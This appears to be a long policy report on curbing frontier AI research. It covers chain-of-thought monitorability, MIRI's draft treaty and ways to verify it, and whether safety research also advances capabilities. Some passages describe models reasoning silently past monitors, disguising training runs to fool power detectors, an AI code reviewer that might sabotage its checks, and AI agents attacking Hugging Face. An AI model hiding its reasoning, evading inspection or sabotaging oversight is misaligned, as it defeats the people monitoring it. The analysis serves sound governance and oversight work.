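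*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that changes to training rewards, as well as changes to architecture, could make a model's written reasoning less useful. It proposes scoring the reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer).

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which is non-binding industry guidance, recommends that developers agree on tests of how readable and faithful a model's reasoning is, and publish the results where appropriate. It also asks them, "all else equal", not to train the reasoning to "look nice", since a model might then learn to write reasoning that is pleasant instead of honest. That qualifier leaves a company free to decide that speed or cost matters more. Delaney, Guest and Araujo's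 *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the case to governments that public safety and national security could come to depend on such monitoring. O'Keefe and Winter argue that companies should not gain capability at the expense of scrutiny.

### What written reasoning still reveals

At the end of 2025, the evidence on whether models' reasoning could be monitored was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, rated most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. In May 2026 AISI still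 judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could deteriorate.

Later results are worse. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

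OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

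These findings weaken the case for a ban on latent reasoning, which otherwise has several advantages. A developer knows whether its model feeds vectors back into itself, an inspector could check the code, and the rule would not affect ordinary chatbots. But every language model reasons in vectors between tokens, so latent-reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in how much calculation they can do before producing readable text. A law could limit the number of layers between readable tokens. However, GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that models can get much better at silent reasoning anyway, and a model could comply with such a law while writing text that people couldn't follow.

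The ban would still be useful for long tasks. Forty minutes of a student's work is far less than an agent needs to plan and carry out an attack lasting several days, so models of the current design probably still have to write down much of such a plan. Latent reasoning could remove that need. A government could also regulate the result instead of the design, by requiring a minimum score on a monitoring test before a company may use an agent for sensitive work. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a company can raise the score with existing techniques, by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. This gives similar performance and more readable reasoning but costs more to run.

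## November 2025: A draft treaty that restricts AI research

A ban on agents or latent reasoning would still let researchers look for better ways to train every other kind of model. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that is probably the most detailed plan for restricting that search. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation developers use and the research they do.

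The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Article VIII contains the rules on research.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. It lists four categories:

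1. better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required
2. methods for spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

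The draft treaty includes the chip categories partly to protect verification. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, so a data center that uses them is easier to hide.

Whether Article VIII applies depends largely on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Few people would call an overnight run that cut training computation by 11% dramatic, but the combined result of a week of such runs might be. The answer may therefore depend on whether officials assess one night or the whole program. The categories concern what the research achieves, so it doesn't matter that an AI ran the experiments.

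The article's wording also seems not to cover scaffolds. The Mendel Gödel Machine greatly raised a model's coding score without any training, so it did not improve a "method for training". The draft's commentary says the prohibition should extend to algorithms used when a finished model runs, but the article itself doesn't clearly cover them.

The treaty would still allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. This exemption would be hard to apply in advance. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a better way to translate text. A regulator reading their paper that year might well have classed it as translation research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on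 the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that telling benign from dangerous AI is a challenge for verification.

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division's review, and they would have to stop "prohibited" research altogether. The draft doesn't say which projects belong in which class. Governments also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The list is long because a company in one country might hire a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, and the draft makes all three countries responsible. Anyone who made a prohibited discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

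The division could also change the categories. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a category's boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The procedure the European Commission proposed for changing its list of AI techniques was much slower, but it let an elected parliament object. Under the draft treaty, an emergency change could prohibit a researcher's project in Brazil overnight, and Brazil would have no vote on whether the change became permanent.

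### The approved list of training methods

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give inspectors access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission for the run. The draft defines methods broadly to include a model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its weights, the way developers select or generate data, and the algorithms for reinforcement learning.

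An inspector with a list of approved methods only has to notice something unfamiliar, which the developer then has to explain, while an inspector with a list of forbidden methods has to recognize a banned method under a new name. It wouldn't matter whether Karpathy's agent was AutoML, because the inspector would look at the changes it made to the training code. Purpose is also easier to establish, because under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

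The list could also expose secret research, because someone who invents a better method in a hidden laboratory would want to use it in a large training run, and most large clusters would be monitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's 2026 follow-up to the draft, describes this check as especially valuable. It also cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list applies only from ten times that much compute, so it does little to prevent such inventions, though it can make them hard to use at scale.

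Another problem is how specific each entry should be. If the list approves a general procedure for adjusting weights, an agent can still search thousands of settings for a better one. If it approves only particular settings, inspectors will have to rule on trivial changes. Data is even harder to regulate, because a list of algorithms wouldn't necessarily catch a developer who trained a model on carefully selected examples, as DeepSeek did with R1. Scher's follow-up suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers use, which models may generate it, or what subjects it covers, but concedes that improvements in data are difficult to define and detect.

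### Why limiting computation isn't enough

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary here. Developers can make AI more capable by using more computation or better algorithms, so capping only one would let progress continue through the other. They cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study.

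If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so they would need about 730 / *g*ᵗ days for the whole run. With no progress in algorithms, that is two years. With progress, it falls quickly:

| Annual fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run needs no approval |
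|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 91 days | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days | 2.6 |

The treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Regulators could lower that limit as algorithms improved, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the limit would have to be 16/27 of an H100, or about 0.6, for the run to still take two years. Governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

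Newer evidence mostly makes the problem look more urgent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier work had suggested. At that rate, the two-year run would take about four months now, a year after the draft came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason step by step. This isn't direct evidence about efficiency, because capabilities can also rise when developers use more computation, but it is a reason not to rely on older averages.

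There is also evidence that small clusters benefit less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that innovations which an earlier estimate credited with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years might yield only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year, at the small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The three-year runs in the table are between about 460,000 and 13 million times larger than that, so their gain probably lies between the two estimates. The paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer.

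This finding helps the case for restricting research, because preventing a single breakthrough might prevent most of a decade's progress. But it also means progress could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues worry about this, and about entirely different approaches to AI that might need few chips, so Article VIII isn't limited to machine learning.

Some critics think restrictions of this kind will fail. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think it may be more feasible for countries to steer development toward technologies that favor defenders and to collaborate on safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap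 to use and very hard to defend against. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on whether AI can be made to favor defenders.

The more people obey Article VIII, the longer it could delay the predicted outcome. In a follow-up, Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a reduction to 10% would turn the 4.2 years in the table into 42. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and replace missing colleagues with AI agents. The draft assumed that the models of August 2025 weren't good enough to advance AI research much by themselves. But prison sentences wouldn't deter agents running on a hidden cluster, and Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of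 the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

### Secret science and free speech

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "restricted data" by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and Scher and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for Article VIII.

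*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld papers in 1940 that might have helped Germany build a bomb, before the government began keeping such research secret. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding a single result can therefore matter a great deal, but these physicists acted voluntarily and knew whom they were keeping it from.

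Only one court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the subject, so no higher court ruled. The case gives some support to secrecy laws, but it also shows that an order against one publisher can achieve little once others have the information.

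Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints, in which the government forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume these are unconstitutional. To justify a prior restraint on national security grounds, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 it could point to the destruction that nuclear weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had shown nothing comparable. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage, but it hardly proves that publishing a particular training method would do irreparable harm to a country.

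Court cases about US encryption rules in the 1990s make a method ban harder to defend. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein said this prevented him from publishing and teaching his own program, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled in his case that source code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms probably count as speech because people write and discuss them, and that a model's weights probably don't because nobody can read them. A ban on releasing a dangerous model would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the method that produced it.

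Congress might do better to restrict experiments but not publication. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld rules about what software does, and that one court allowed a prosecution over the export of software that simulates nuclear reactions to proceed. Forbidding a company to run a particular kind of training experiment looks more like those rules than like censorship. Article VIII's bans on teaching and publishing are more vulnerable to legal challenge. The best precedent for them may be a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a law stopping a human rights group from teaching terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully.

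A treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because it can't override the US Constitution. Much of the law is also unsettled, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. MIRI presents a retitled version of the legal analysis, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), as a starting point for future work.

### Repression and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and records of what researchers are doing. The follow-up on verification also warns that governments could use its methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against projects that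 pursue superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues mainly reply that doing nothing carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument only works for people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others will see new powers over scientists today, meant to guard against something that may never happen. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already conducts surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multinational control as safeguards. But AI research involves many more people than bomb design. They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences draw about 70,000 people.

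The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems, even though between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its training limit by mid-2025. Developers could train those models further with up to 10²³ FLOP, which would allow modest updates but not major improvements. The bigger drawback would be the loss of future systems. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. Someone who believes that forecast has strong reasons both to fear the research and to want it. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs the benefits, but people who put the probability far lower could reasonably disagree.

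### How a research ban would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in controlling AI and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. Amendments would need a consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

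*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared eight sets of international agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Some set time limits, such as the 15 years in the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, but they mainly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke argues that a treaty limiting AI should last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

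Finke would let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with only four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center is about four months, so if a country outside the treaty started to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. This would make governments more willing to join, but also make the treaty much easier to abandon than the MIRI draft.

Good conditions for relaxing a ban are hard to write. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but good behavior by older models is little evidence that more capable ones will behave well, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide to the danger, but governments would find it harder to agree on how much progress is enough. Finke considers asking a council of experts to decide, and warns that governments may resist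 because the experts could be more or less cautious than the governments are.

Finke's plan limits computation, and governments can raise that limit in small steps and lower it again if something goes wrong. A ban on research is harder to lift gradually, because nobody can take back a published training method. Governments could still add methods to the approved list one at a time and test the resulting models before adding more. A fixed end date would also favor developers who had broken a research ban, because they would be the best prepared when it ended. Finke expects developers to prepare for a burst of work if they are confident that a treaty will lapse.

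## 2025 to 2026: How a ban on AI research could be verified

Governments would be reluctant to join a research ban unless they could tell whether their rivals were obeying it. It looks possible to verify a limit on large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. A ban on research would be harder to verify because research leaves inspectors much less to look for.

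### Why research is harder to see than training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyzes how the visible signs of a hidden data center change with its size. A site with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000, the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. With 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container that looks ordinary from outside. A program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

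Inspectors who already know where a data center is could put a power meter on it. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use pulses. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this pulse and tested it on simulated data. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid 13% of runs through a full day of monitoring, but small-scale tests suggested it would make training take about two to four times as much computation.

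However, the detector looks for one dominant training run. The simulated data center has several small runs in the background even when it is operating as declared, and the detector has to ignore them. It might therefore miss a research program that consisted entirely of such runs.

### How much computing power research takes

The best evidence on how small the experiments can be comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the hardware where he could. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher's follow-up to the draft treaty relies on this finding.

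The transformer's inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Eight H100s running at full speed could repeat all their experiments in about an hour and a half, while drawing roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The MIRI draft would let people own 16 H100s without monitoring.

But the innovations that took little computation are mostly the older ones. Barnett's list has eight from 2024, and seven of them took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than three months' work for eight H100s at full speed. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the largest training run the draft would allow. These figures measure what well-supplied researchers used, which may be far more than they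 needed. They also leave out failed experiments and all research on the stages after pre-training.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The rules recommended too little data, partly because the test models were small. DeepMind corrected them in 2022 with experiments that took about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for, measured logarithmically, to this correction and the switch to transformers. Both changes matter more at larger scale.

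A secret laboratory could therefore try out ideas with little computation but might not learn which ones were useful. This is only partly reassuring, because a ban would give researchers a reason to look for methods that work on a few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they had more computation to use every year.

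### How many people could do it

Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that there are about 5,000 such technical staff, based on a total of 2,708 contributors listed for six leading models and an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. The number who matter most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of relevant researchers.

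Governments could track where several thousand AI researchers work. They did something similar through the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. If fifty leading AI researchers disappeared at about the same time, an intelligence agency would have reason to ask where they had gone.

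### Finding secret projects

Scher groups the 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* by target. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five concern monitored chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. In one of these, national leaders announce that secret AI research is a serious offense even if a superior orders it.

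Whistleblowers come first on the list. As a precedent, Scher cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could expose any project large enough to include someone with doubts about it. They intrude little on privacy, and governments could introduce them right away. But a secret state laboratory pays no fines, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards. An informant in an authoritarian country may also risk prison or worse. The MIRI draft therefore has countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation.

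A tip about banned research is most useful if inspectors can search the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. The MIRI draft includes a weaker version, in which the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a search of its own site. Even if the Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving during that time, but staff could wipe the laboratory's disks without leaving the building.

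Searches of files and computers are among the most intrusive mechanisms on the list. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. No such court exists for AI, so this system would take longer to set up than a reward program.

### Watching known organizations

OpenAI and DeepSeek could not hide that they employ AI researchers, so inspectors could work inside such companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector at an AI company who attended meetings and read experiment logs might notice a team drifting back into restricted work, or an employee approving an agent's changes without reading them.

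The auditor would also see the company's secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a company can protect its secrets when it has chosen to admit an evaluator. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

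A treaty could similarly have auditors see everything but report only whether a company had complied. However, the MIRI draft would use auditors from the United States and China. A Chinese auditor at Anthropic would learn the kind of information that Anthropic had kept from its competitors, and an American auditor at DeepSeek would learn the same kind of information about DeepSeek. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Domestic auditors are a more realistic start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

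AI-assisted code review could reduce how many of a company's secrets inspectors see. A program would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a file that contains a new training algorithm. It could check the work of an AI agent that runs hundreds of experiments in two days, which a human auditor would struggle to do. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the program had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that the AI model doing the review was not sabotaging it.

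Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that the company can't explain. A better score can only prompt an investigation, so this would be a fallback when inspectors have little access. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that one common measure, how well a model predicts text after pre-training, is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that comes later. A company that secretly improved its reinforcement learning would therefore pass a check based on that measure.

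### Checking chips and guarding models

The MIRI draft would require reviews of the code for large training runs on monitored chips, which could expose a secret research team when it tried to scale up a discovery. A rough precedent is the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. AI companies would consider their training code at least as sensitive as that missile data, so Scher suggests automating the reviews.

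The review would have to cover much more than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million other chips are unaccounted for, enough for more than 100,000 clusters of eight.

Most of these tools also don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research and development. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which the world keeps building chips. In the model, having more chips brings a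 secret advance to the frontier sooner, which leaves other countries less time to respond. Even with monitoring at half the assumed cost, cooperation lasts only until about month 32. Countries that began developing their verification tools after signing could use up most of that time.

The three remaining mechanisms are meant to deny violators the means to do research. One is to prevent anyone from developing an AI system that could do it, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. It is largely too late to prevent this, since developers already use agents to improve training code, and the limit would also make future models worse at ordinary programming. Another is to stop such models from spreading. As a precedent, Scher cites an export-control agreement that added hacking software to its list in 2013. Tighter security at AI companies would have little effect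 on the public's privacy, but Scher doubts that it could keep out a determined state, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The last is to protect existing algorithms and data, which would mainly delay violators because an algorithmic secret is often small enough for a person to remember.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher has three violators in mind: a secret state project, a known company, and a lone researcher or small academic group. The main mechanisms would work very differently against each:

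| Mechanism | Secret state project | Known company | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | Probably the best chance | Strong | Little use if nobody else knows |
| Challenge inspections | Useful with a location and no veto | Useful for undeclared sites | Useful after a tip |
| Resident auditors | Not present | Strong | Not present |
| AI-assisted code review | Never sees the code | Strong for declared code | Never sees the code |
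| Review of large training runs | Works if the project uses monitored chips | Strong | Works if the researcher scales up |
| Security for model weights | Weak | No help, as the company has the models | Some help |

Known companies are the easiest to check, because they have offices, payrolls and legal businesses to lose. Their weak point is an employee who tests an idea from work on a private cluster, and so effectively becomes a lone researcher with excellent training.

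A lone researcher could go undetected for years but would probably make slow progress. To turn a discovery into a powerful model, the researcher would have to rent chips, find partners or publish, and governments could watch for all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. However, none of the mechanisms would reliably catch an entirely new approach to AI that needed neither partners nor many chips.

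Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and a state is best placed to build one. A state project with enough chips of its own might never use a monitored cluster, but it would need staff, who might reveal the project.

Scher's speculative guess is that a credibly enforced ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort were proportional to the number of people, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 technical staff would still be working. Luan's figure of fewer than 150 people suggests that this could be enough to build a frontier model, but only if the right people joined the same secret project and had enough chips.

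### When AI does the research

Whistleblowing and interviews depend on people being involved in the research. An AI agent can't collect a reward or seek asylum, and a secret project could run as many copies of it as the project's chips allowed. Scher expects that once AI can do most of the work, a violator will need computing power but no longer need human experts.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

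progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a secret laboratory had as many researchers as a leading company but a thousandth of its computing power, it would progress at about 4.5% of the company's speed, since 0.001^0.45 is roughly 0.045. If agents then multiplied its labor by 100, its speed would rise about 12.6-fold, to 56% of the company's speed without agents. This estimate probably understates how well enforcement would work, because the agents would use some of the laboratory's scarce chips, and the formula assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments. Researchers disagree about how far that is true. If it is mostly false, limits on chips would still slow secret research after AI had replaced the staff.

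Automation would also make some monitoring easier. Inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to reading everything an agent writes than to reading all of a person's messages, because people have a right to privacy. AI companies already screen their models' work for forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons, and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every chip would be much harder, and a user might disguise the research as permitted work.

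The screening would also have to cover very small sites, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. So the MIRI draft's exemption for small clusters becomes harder to defend as agents get better at research.

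## 2017 to 2026: Attempts to separate safety research from capabilities research

Even if inspectors could enforce a ban on AI research, someone would have to decide which research it forbids. Most proposals aim to stop capabilities research and let safety research continue. But one of the best-known products of safety research also made commercial AI much more useful.

### Learning from human feedback

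*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a method for training AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict these choices and used its reward estimates to train the agent. If the network gave two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people would choose the first was e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a one-point lead meant a probability of about 73%. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behavior.

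In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible ways to make AI do what people want would involve people judging its actions. Most researchers he talked to thought this would cost too much. He wanted to get a basic version working so that people could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided.

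OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. A critic commenting on Christiano's post credited most of that success to human feedback, and compared ChatGPT's effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT caught on largely because it was easy to use. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

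A regulator in 2017 would have had to predict all this from a paper about Atari games and simulated robots. More than five years later, well-informed people still disagreed about how much the research had sped up AI.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to settle such disputes by measurement in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

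They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, while a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 88.8% |
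| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards (jailbreaks) | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

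Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS behaves like another capability test. MT-Bench measures roughly what training on human feedback is meant to improve.

The formula used to measure safety can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, where lower is better. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1%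 correlation.

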